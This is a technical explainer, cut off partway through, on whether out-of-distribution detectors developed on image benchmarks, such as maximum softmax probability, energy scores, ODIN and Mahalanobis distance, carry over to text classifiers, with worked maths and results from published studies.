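# Whether out-of-distribution detectors developed on image benchmarks transfer to text classifiers

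## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and what changes from images to text

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside a classifier and flags inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as that data and OOD otherwise. Classifiers need this check because they assign every input to one of their classes, even when none fits. A program that sorts news headlines into seven topics will assign a restaurant review to one of the seven, sometimes with a high probability. In a working system, a person would check the flagged texts. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) tested almost this exact case in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*. They trained a classifier on headlines from the news site HuffPost, gave it customer reviews from Yelp, and measured how well eight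 detectors distinguished the two.

All eight of those detectors came from computer vision. Researchers designed most OOD detectors for image classifiers and tuned them on image benchmarks, and many of the same methods now run on text. How much of their performance carries over depends on what one measures.

### From an input to a score

A modern text classifier works in stages. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network called an encoder turns each token into a vector. Pooling then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, the embedding. A final layer converts the embedding into one raw number per class; these numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Last, the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

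$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

An image classifier has much the same stages, with a grid of pixels at the start instead of tokens.

A classifier can be confident about an input that belongs to none of its classes because of the softmax. The softmax outputs always sum to one over the known classes, so they leave no probability for "none of these". The exponential also grows fast, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its top class a probability of 91% on average.

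A detector computes a single number, the detector score $S(x)$, from some part of this pipeline and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. If high scores indicate familiar inputs, the detector accepts $x$ as ID when $S(x) \ge \gamma$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some papers flip the sign. The score can be the probability of the top class, known as maximum softmax probability (MSP), or a distance between the input's embedding and the embeddings of the training data. Evaluators usually choose the threshold so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass, as *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs will look like.

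A post-hoc detector reads values from an already trained classifier without changing it, while a training-time method changes how the classifier is trained. The best-known training-time method is outlier exposure, from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given examples from a separate collection of outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), is organized around the same split, under the names "training-agnostic" and "training-driven".

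Five of the eight post-hoc detectors that Baran and colleagues tested must first be given statistics from the ID training or validation set, such as the stored embeddings of the training texts. A post-hoc detector also relies on the classifier's existing embedding, and the quality of that embedding matters a great deal for text.

### Three metrics, and a trap in one of them

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.55 and 0.50. The ID inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all three OOD inputs, giving six correctly ordered pairs. Those at 0.80 and 0.60 each score higher than two, giving four more. Ten of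 the twelve possible pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 83%.

AUROC needs no threshold and stays the same whichever group counts as positive, whereas AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on that choice. Precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that the detector finds. A random detector's AUPR roughly equals the share of positives in the test set, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without that share. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a film-review classifier against product reviews and reported an AUROC of 95%. The AUPR was 99% with ID as the positive group, where chance was 89%, and 60% with OOD as the positive group, where chance was 11%.

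FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. It describes one strict operating point, which is closer to how a deployed system operates. Papers differ on which group counts as positive, so the same detector and scores can give two different FPR95 figures. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, report the share of OOD images that pass when 95% of ID images pass. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report the share of ID inputs that are wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. In the seven-input example, letting at least 95% of ID inputs pass means letting all four pass, so the threshold is 0.60 and one of the three OOD inputs also passes, which gives an FPR95 of 33%. Catching at least 95% of OOD inputs means catching all three, so the threshold has to be above 0.85 and two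 of the four ID inputs are wrongly flagged, which gives an FPR95 of 50%.

Papers differ on whether OOD or ID is the positive class, and the difference does not follow the divide between images and text. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard image benchmark, treats OOD as positive, while *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes ID as the usual positive class. Anyone copying FPR95 figures from several papers into one table has to check which class each paper treats as positive.

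Detectors with similar AUROCs can also have very different FPR95s. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether detectors could spot Reddit posts given to a model that summarises news articles. A nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 94.5%, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance (distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for how the data spread) reached 98.6%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the nearest-neighbour detector let through 51% of the Reddit posts, while the Mahalanobis detector let through 2.4%.

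### What researchers test on

The usual image protocol is to train a classifier on one collection of images and test the detector on others. In one benchmark, a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds), and detectors are tested on two groups of OOD images. The "near" group comes from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects. The "far" group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. They also set aside separate OOD images for tuning, because tuning on the test images had made the results in several earlier papers overoptimistic.

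Text research has its own recurring datasets. The average lengths below are those that Baran and colleagues measured on the versions they used.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 22,500 requests to a digital assistant, plus 1,200 it does not support | 150 intents | short queries |
| 20 Newsgroups | about 18,000 posts to discussion groups | 20 topics | 219 to 407, by topic group |
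| News Category | about 210,000 HuffPost headlines | 42 topics, often merged | 10 |
| SST-2 | almost 70,000 sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | 10 |
| IMDB | 50,000 full-length film reviews | positive, negative | 231 |
| Yelp | almost 600,000 reviews of businesses | positive, negative | 133 |

These six datasets cover the three ways of getting OOD text that Lang and colleagues distinguish. With 20 Newsgroups and News Category, researchers usually train on some topics and hold out the rest. With the three review collections, they train on one and test on another. Only CLINC150 has OOD examples written for the purpose. To build it, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019, *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*) paid crowd workers to write requests that a user might reasonably make but that fit none of the 150 intents, such as "how are my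 sports teams doing". Crowd workers also wrote the supported requests through the same kind of task, so the two sets are similar in style.

That resemblance makes CLINC150 hard. Larson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the supported requests, then flagged a request as unsupported if the model's top-class probability fell below a threshold. This method classified 96% of supported requests correctly but detected only 52% of unsupported ones.

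Vocabulary alone is enough to distinguish the review collections SST-2, IMDB and Yelp from one another. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a simple classifier on word counts, using labelled examples from both datasets in each pair. Its AUROC was at least 99.8% for every pairing of the three, compared with 72% for five News Category topics against the remaining ones. The differences in length shown in the table would probably be enough too. A detector that separates IMDB from SST-2 may therefore be detecting little more than differences in vocabulary or length.

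### Two kinds of shift

The datasets also differ in what changes between ID and OOD. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Under background shift, the classes still apply, but something unrelated to the label changes, as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews. Words like "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "book" replaces "movie". Both examples come from Arora and colleagues. The restaurant review in the news classifier combines both shifts, since it fits none of the topics and its style differs from that of news.

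The image and text literatures partly differ on whether a detector should flag a background shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution, because the right answer is still "dog", and their extended benchmark penalises a detector for rejecting it. Arora and colleagues and Baran and colleagues score detectors on how well they flag the equivalent change in text. The same behaviour could therefore raise a method's score on one benchmark and lower it on another because the benchmarks define the task differently, not because images differ from text.

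### What is different about text

Lang and colleagues name three differences between language and vision. The most important for classifiers is that text is discrete. Some image detectors change every pixel slightly before they compute a score, and the result is still an image. A word such as "refund" can't be changed slightly, so a detector of this type needs a substitute, such as changing the token vectors slightly. Discreteness also helps in creating artificial outliers. Replacing words in a real sentence, with careful filtering, produces good ones, whereas adding noise to pixels has worked less well. The other two differences are complex outputs (a translation system produces a whole sequence, and errors can build up along it) and context, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Both matter less for a classifier that assigns one label to one text.

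Texts also vary in length, whereas image pipelines typically resize every picture to a fixed grid. Pooling reduces a text of any length to one vector, often by averaging its token vectors, which can remove what made the text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues show this with two-token sequences. In their example, each ID sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The ID tokens are far from the OOD tokens, but both kinds of sequence average to roughly (0, 0), so a detector given only the average cannot separate them.

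Image and text classifiers also differ in pretraining. In the standard image benchmarks, the classifier has mostly learned from the ID images alone, while a current text classifier usually starts from an encoder pretrained on a large and varied body of text and is then fine-tuned on the labelled task. Pretraining has a large effect on detection. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained many kinds of model on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and applied the same detector, MSP, to each. Models without pretraining were often near chance or below it. When the outliers were 20 Newsgroups posts, catching 95% of them with these models meant falsely flagging nearly all of the film reviews. Pretrained models beat chance on all five OOD collections, though they still did not separate the groups cleanly. Because the detector was the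 same throughout, the improvement came from the classifier. Text results from before and after the introduction of pretrained encoders are therefore hard to compare, and a detector that works on text may do so because of the encoder.

Finally, the meaning of a text depends on word order. Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines by shuffling words among the headlines of each news topic, keeping the number of words in each headline the same. A human reader would reject these at once. On the topics the classifier knew, the best of the eight detectors reached an AUROC of 67.6% and the worst 50.6%, which is about chance. The same detectors mostly did very well on texts in foreign languages, with the best at 99.6%. Baran and colleagues concluded that pretrained models still tend to treat a text as a bag of words when classifying it. Another possible explanation is that word order hardly matters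 for sorting headlines by topic, so fine-tuning did not train the network to preserve it. In either case, shuffling the words barely changes the embedding the detector uses, so the detector has little evidence that the headline is abnormal.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

The claim that an image detector transfers to text can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a method transfers if it produces a usable score on text after its statistics are recomputed from text embeddings and its threshold is reset. Nearly any method that uses only embeddings or logits meets this standard, because those are vectors whatever the input is. Refitting can be more or less thorough, though. Baran and colleagues kept each method's settings at the values its original paper recommended, without searching for better ones, and they acknowledge that this may have affected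 the results. A poor score under those conditions could reflect settings chosen for images rather than the method itself.

In a stronger sense, a method transfers if it beats a simple baseline on text, normally MSP. This is what a practitioner wants to know, because MSP needs no extra computation. The result can depend on the pair of datasets and the kind of shift, so beating MSP on one pair is weak evidence that the method will beat it on another.

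The strongest claim is that methods rank the same on text as on images, so that someone could choose a text detector from an image leaderboard. This requires a stable ranking on images, which is doubtful. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for ImageNet, a large image collection. Averaged over five OOD collections, ReAct, which trims unusually high activations inside the network, has an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 81.6% for MSP and 66.7% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance scores 89.8% on the collection of textures, seven points above MSP, and 48.5% on the hardest of the five, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also found that no single method performed best across image datasets.

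A detector's performance also depends on how the classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 image classifiers that share one architecture and differ only in their training. Many of the detectors worked well with the standard training recipe and worse with others. Fine-tuning a language model is very different from that recipe, so when detectors rank differently on image and text benchmarks, the change in training may matter as much as the change from images to text.

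## Detectors that read the classifier's output

The detectors that need the least computation use only the logits, the classifier's raw class scores. Logits have the same form whether the input is text or an image, so most of these detectors' formulas can be applied to text unchanged. But how well the resulting scores separate out-of-distribution text from in-distribution text depends partly on how many classes the classifier has.

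### Maximum softmax probability

MSP is the probability of the top class. Dividing the softmax fraction through by its numerator gives a form that is easier to reason about:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)}}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) both have gaps of 3 and 4, so both give an MSP of $1/(1 + e^{-3} + e^{-4}) = 0.936$, even though the second set of logits is much larger.

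MSP can fail on text when an unsupported input is phrased like supported ones. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) gives the example of a phone without Bluetooth whose owner asks the assistant to turn Bluetooth on. Many supported commands have the form "Turn on ... please", so the classifier may assign one of them a high probability.

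### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$S_T(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The classifier is trained at temperature $T = 1$, and the detector then uses a larger value, often 1,000. This moves every probability close to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The probabilities are then useless as a measure of confidence, but the detector only needs them to rank inputs, and raising $T$ can change that ranking.

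*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced the detector ODIN, explains the change with a Taylor expansion. At high temperature the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest:

$$U_1(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne \hat{y}} (z_{\hat{y}} - z_j)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. At $T = 1$, the class with the second-highest score contributes far more than those with lower scores, because the exponential makes the terms for large gaps almost zero.

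Suppose an ID input has logits (6, 4, −4) and an OOD input has (6, 3, 3). At $T = 1$ their MSPs are 0.881 and 0.909, so the OOD input wrongly scores higher. At $T = 100$ they are 0.347 and 0.340, which is the correct order. The average gap between the largest logit and the others is 6 for the ID input and 3 for the OOD input. This pattern is realistic for images. A photograph of a dog gives a high logit for "dog", a fairly high one for "cat" and low ones for "car" and "truck", whereas an unfamiliar image may give one high logit and similar, lower logits for the other classes. Text classes can overlap in the same way, as business and politics do in news.

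The measured benefit of temperature scaling on text is small. In *kFolden*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) applied it to topic classifiers built on RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder. Each classifier was an ensemble in which each member trained with one class hidden. On six topic collections, AUROC rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points. They chose the temperature $T$ using OOD validation texts and included $T = 1$ (no scaling) among the candidates, so the procedure was unlikely to do much harm, and even these small gains somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

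### The energy score

The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -T\log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

and recommend $T = 1$. Low energy suggests an ID input, so the detector score is $-E(x)$. The logits (4, 1, 0) have an energy of about −4.07 and (10, 7, 6) about −10.07, so energy separates two inputs that MSP treats as identical.

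The two scores are related by $\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + z_{\max}$. In the example, adding the top logit to the energy gives −0.066 in both cases, the logarithm of 0.936. ID inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel in MSP. In an illustration from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

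A CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on six collections of OOD images, with the threshold set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass. The energy score reduced the share of OOD images that pass from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

Energy is also more similar to high-temperature MSP than the formulas suggest. When MSP is near 1, the identity above makes $-E(x)$ almost equal to the top logit, which is the mean logit plus $\frac{K-1}{K}U_1$. If the mean logit varies little between inputs, both scores therefore rank inputs largely by $U_1$. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Liu and colleagues, where AUROC was 91.1% for ODIN and 91.9% for energy. It may also explain why they found that a high temperature hurts energy. As $T$ grows, $-E(x)$ approaches a constant plus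 the mean logit, so the gaps no longer affect the score.

Energy's success on images may not carry over to other kinds of data. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of ID inputs because the loss pushes up the logit of the correct class. But the loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding 6 to every logit of an input lowers its energy by 6 without changing its loss. Nothing in the loss forces an unfamiliar input to have high energy, so whether it does has to be tested for each kind of data.

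Liu and colleagues left work beyond images for later, and others have since tested energy on requests to dialogue systems. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) finds that energy separates supported from unsupported requests better than softmax scores do on the same trained intent classifier, though some unsupported requests still passed the energy threshold. Intent classifiers often have dozens of classes or more, which allows energy scores to differ from MSP.

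### Why the scores coincide with two classes

That room almost disappears in sentiment classification, where many text datasets have only two classes. Suppose the logits are $z$ and $-z$. Then

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|z|}}, \qquad -E = \log\left(e^{z} + e^{-z}\right) = |z| + \log\left(1 + e^{-2|z|}\right)$$

Both scores depend only on $|z|$ and increase with it. The slope of $-E$ is $\tanh|z|$, which is positive for any nonzero $z$. Both scores therefore rank inputs in the same order, so their AUROCs are equal. With $z = 1$ the scores are 0.881 and 1.127, and with $z = 3$ they are 0.998 and 3.002.

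Real logits are not exactly opposite. If they are $a$ and $b$, the negative energy becomes

$$-E = \frac{a+b}{2} + \log\left(2\cosh\frac{a-b}{2}\right)$$

so energy can depart from MSP only through the mean logit $(a+b)/2$. Training does little to move that mean. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the correct class and 0 for the other), and with two classes these gradients are equal and opposite. Each training step thus shifts the two output weight vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their sum stays near its starting value, which is small under the usual random initialisation. Hence the rankings are almost identical in practice, though a few inputs with very similar gaps may swap places.

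With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of inputs, because the score $S_T = 1/(1 + e^{-|a-b|/T})$ rises with the gap between the logits, $|a-b|$, at every temperature $T$.

A near-tie between MSP and energy on film reviews therefore follows from arithmetic and isn't evidence of whether energy works on text. Testing that requires a task with more classes.

### ODIN and the problem of discrete tokens

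ODIN combines a high temperature with a small change to the input:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\right)$$

The detector first runs the image through the classifier and finds the top class. It then uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the top-class probability. It moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction, runs the altered image through the classifier and uses the new $S_T(\tilde{x})$ as the score.

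To first order, the step increases each input's $\log S_T$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. ID images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same initial score, so their scores rise more and the difference between the groups widens.

ODIN's gains over MSP on images could be very large. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, accepting 95% of ID images meant also accepting 34.7% of OOD images with MSP, but 4.3% with ODIN. The gains were much smaller when the OOD images came from the same collection as the training images. A DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes separated them from the other 20 with an AUROC of 76.6% using MSP and 77.8% using ODIN. Held-out topics in a text dataset are more like this harder test than like CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, so ODIN might gain little on them even if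 it could be adapted perfectly to text.

ODIN's input perturbation is hard to define for text because tokens are discrete indices into a vocabulary, and no gradient exists with respect to an index. *NoiER* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) describes ODIN as applicable to any type of classification model. That is true of the temperature scaling, but applying the perturbation to text requires choosing what to perturb.

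The closest equivalent of a pixel is a coordinate of the token embedding, the vector that the encoder looks up for each token. A gradient exists there, but three things differ from images:

- The altered vector usually matches no token, so the encoder receives an input that no text could produce. An altered photograph is still a valid image.
- The size of a suitable step changes with the encoder. The ODIN experiments searched values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.004 for images, and there is no reason for that range to suit token vectors.
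- The sum of absolute gradients runs over every coordinate of every token. Text length can therefore affect how much the score rises.

Zheng and colleagues perturbed the last feature layer of a text classifier rather than the tokens. They tested this on CLINC150, a dataset of assistant requests with 150 intents, and on Chinese requests to Samsung's assistant Bixby. For the Bixby data they used two OOD sets, one of requests from 310 held-out intents, which resemble the supported intents, and one of chitchat and nonsense.

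| OOD test | MSP, AUROC (%) | ODIN on features, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, unsupported requests | 92.9 | 95.1 |
| Bixby, held-out intents | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Bixby, chitchat and nonsense | 88.4 | 90.3 |

ODIN is ahead in each row, but it is doubtful that the perturbation deserves the credit. Suppose the perturbed layer feeds the logits directly, with a weight vector $w_k$ for each class. The gradient of $\log S_T$ with respect to that layer is then

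$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(w_{\hat{y}} - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)$$

where the $p_k$ are the probabilities at temperature $T$. At a high temperature every $p_k$ is close to $1/K$, so the direction of the step depends almost entirely on the predicted class. Two requests with the same predicted class get nearly the same addition to their logits, however different their wording. With two classes, the step widens every input's gap by the same constant and leaves the ranking untouched.

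This version of ODIN therefore loses the signal that helped on images, which was differences in how sensitive the whole network is to its input. Most of the gain on CLINC150 probably came from the temperature, which can have a large effect when there are 150 classes. Even on images, temperature scaling generally contributes more than the perturbation, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

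Tuning is another obstacle. The ODIN experiments used 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. The original paper reports that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but someone deploying a text classifier may have no OOD examples. MSP and energy at $T = 1$ require tuning only the threshold.

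### MSP on images, text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced MSP as a baseline and tested it on vision, language and speech in the same paper. They warned that "vision-only demonstrations may not transfer well to other architectures and datasets". The table shows some of their results.

| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN, photographs of scenes | 95 |
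| CIFAR-100 photographs | SUN, photographs of scenes | 91 |
| IMDB film reviews | product reviews | 95 |
| IMDB film reviews | snippets by professional film critics | 94 |
| Reuters news, 40 topics | 12 held-out topics | 95 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 15 topics | 5 held-out topics | 75 |
| Newswire | tweets | 80 |
| Newswire | weblogs | 61 |
| English speech | English speech with street noise | 100 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85 |

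The text results range from 61% to 95%, so the choice of datasets mattered more than the step from images to text. The two newswire rows come from a tagger that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and the detector scored single words in context. Weblogs are closer to newswire in style than tweets are. The tagger gave its top label an average probability of 93% on weblog words, so few of them had the low top-label probability that MSP relies on to flag an input.

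The text classifiers were very simple. The IMDB classifier averaged 50-dimensional word vectors, learned from scratch, and applied a linear layer. Hendrycks and Gimpel also excluded misclassified ID inputs from the evaluation, which inflates the detector's measured performance because those inputs tend to have lower MSPs.

### Pretrained encoders, and a puzzle about simple models

Four years later, a similar classifier did far worse in SST-2 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. Their OOD datasets were 20 Newsgroups, Multi30K (image captions), RTE and SNLI (pairs of sentences), and WMT16 (the English half of a translation dataset). The figures are AUROCs in percent for the MSP detector. Word2vec and GloVe are sets of pretrained word vectors, and the LSTM and the ConvNet are older kinds of neural network that take these vectors as input.

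| Model | 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 17 | 77 | 63 | 56 | 58 | 54.2 |
| Averaged word2vec | 19 | 75 | 47 | 58 | 60 | 51.8 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 44 | 55 | 36 | 53 | 58 | 49.3 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 64 | 73 | 77 | 74 | 74 | 72.5 |
| BERT Base | 83 | 93 | 89 | 92 | 85 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 87 | 91 | 89 | 90 | 85 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 90 | 89 | 90 | 92 | 83 | 88.7 |

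An AUROC of 17% means that a random newsgroup post got a higher MSP than a random film review 83% of the time. Another older model, the ConvNet with GloVe vectors, beat chance throughout, but every pretrained transformer did better on average.

The model with the best AUROC did not have the fewest false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD texts, BERT Large wrongly flagged 30.5% of the film reviews on average, BERT Base 33.0% and RoBERTa 43.0%. When the OOD texts were image captions, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 61% of the reviews and BERT Base 22%, although their AUROCs were 89% and 93%. Because SST-2 has two classes, switching to an energy score or a higher temperature would have changed these results very little.

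It is unclear why averaged word vectors gave an AUROC of about 95% on IMDB in 2016 but 52% on SST-2 in 2020. The 2016 result excluded misclassified reviews, but that cannot account for the difference. The classifier got 11.9% of the IMDB test reviews wrong, and even if all of those had scored below every OOD review, including them would have lowered the AUROC only from 95% to about 84%.

Text length is plausibly part of the explanation. IMDB reviews are full-length, and one of the OOD sets in the 2016 test consisted of short snippets. SST-2 reviews are single sentences, whereas newsgroup posts are often hundreds of words long. Simple models may have given higher MSPs to longer texts, which would help detection when the ID texts are longer than the OOD texts and hurt it when they are shorter.

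The mechanism is easy to see in a bag-of-words model, because each word adds its weight to the gap between the two logits. If a ten-word review contains two strongly positive words worth 1.5 each, the gap is 3 and the MSP is 0.953. The words in a 300-word post about motorcycles might lean towards one class by only 0.02 each on average, but together they make a gap of 6 and an MSP of 0.998. The highest and lowest values in the bag-of-words row, 77% on captions and 17% on newsgroup posts, fit this explanation.

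This is an inference, since neither study varied length while holding the rest fixed, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it. Averaging removes the growth with length, yet averaged word2vec did almost as badly on newsgroups as the bag of words. Averages over long texts vary less, so the posts may all have landed in one region that the classifier happened to label confidently. RTE passages are generally longer than SNLI captions, but the bag-of-words model did better on RTE. The studies also differed in their word vectors and in the kind of OOD text. Cutting every text to the same number of words would be a simple test.

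Jang and Lukasiewicz provide a further check, because their OOD texts are longer than the ID texts in some pairings and shorter in others. They fine-tuned five pretrained models on each of three datasets and used MSP to detect texts from the other two. For comparison, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from individual words and uses no pretraining.

| ID texts (average tokens) | OOD texts | BERT, AUROC (%) | Naive Bayes, AUROC (%) |
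|---|---|---|---|
| News titles (10) | COVID-19 tweets | 75.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and fake news titles (17) | COVID-19 tweets | 58.1 | 52.1 |
| COVID-19 tweets (42) | both sets of titles | 40.7 | 73.2 |

Longer texts do not always get higher MSPs. If they did, the tweets should have been the easiest ID set, but they were the hardest for BERT. Naive Bayes did best with the shortest ID texts, although its word weighting (TF-IDF) is usually combined with a length adjustment that would weaken any effect of length. Length may still explain why the bag-of-words model collapsed on newsgroups.

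The same results limit what one can conclude from SST-2 about pretraining. Every pretrained transformer beat chance on every OOD set when SST-2 was ID, but all five pretrained models fell below chance when tweets were ID, with AUROCs between 40.7% and 42.3%. They detected OOD text poorly even though they were far better classifiers than naive Bayes, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 83 for BERT against 37 for naive Bayes.

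Jang and Lukasiewicz attribute the failure to models that exploit superficial patterns in the training data and then give high probabilities to unfamiliar text. Overlap between the classes may also have contributed. The tweets are labelled with five grades of sentiment, so a negative tweet can split its probability between "negative" and "extremely negative" and get a low MSP even though it is ID. This is the (6, 4, −4) pattern from the temperature example, and a high temperature has the best chance of improving on MSP when classes overlap like this.

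## Detectors that measure distance from the training data

RoBERTa-base represents each text with an embedding of 768 numbers, which a two-class sentiment classifier reduces to two logits. Texts with very different embeddings can therefore have the same logits, and MSP and energy cannot tell such texts apart. Distance-based detectors compare an input's embedding with those of the training data, so they can rank inputs differently from MSP even when there are only two classes.

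Whether measuring distance helps depends on where the OOD inputs lie. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built two artificial datasets of points in a plane. In one, the OOD points were far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes, so a linear classifier was very confident about them. MSP scored an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point scored 100%. In the other, the OOD points were near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points. MSP scored 100% on this dataset, and distance scored 32.5%.

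### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known distance detector comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the classifier and keep each embedding $f(x)$.
2. Average the embeddings of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from each embedding its own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the differences, shared by all classes.
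4. Measure the squared distance from a new embedding to every class mean and keep the smallest.

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The detector score is $-d(x)$. The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. An embedding at (2, 0) has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while one at (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, although both are at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean.

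The method assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues argue for this by showing that, if the embeddings were distributed this way, the quadratic terms would cancel between any two classes and the class probabilities would take exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also be accurate on embeddings with other distributions, so its accuracy doesn't show that the assumption holds.

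Image embeddings often don't fit the Gaussian model. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that their lengths vary much more than they would under that model, and that the detector systematically mistakes OOD images with short embeddings for in-distribution ones. Scaling every embedding to the same length reduces the problem.

The strong first image results depended on two additions to the basic score. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs, the basic score had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP and 96.7% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues raised it to 99.1% by perturbing the input, much as ODIN does, and combining distances from several layers. The text experiments below use neither addition, so they test the version that did worse than ODIN on this pair of datasets.

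The basic version has done badly on other image classifiers. In *MahaVar* (2026), its average AUROC was 66.9%, against 78.7% for MSP and 82.8% for the length-scaled version. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) links such differences to the model's pretraining, which changes the geometry of its embeddings.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that scales every training embedding to length one and stores it. For a new input $x$, the detector scales the embedding in the same way and finds the Euclidean distance $r_k(x)$ to the $k$-th closest stored embedding. The score is $-r_k(x)$.

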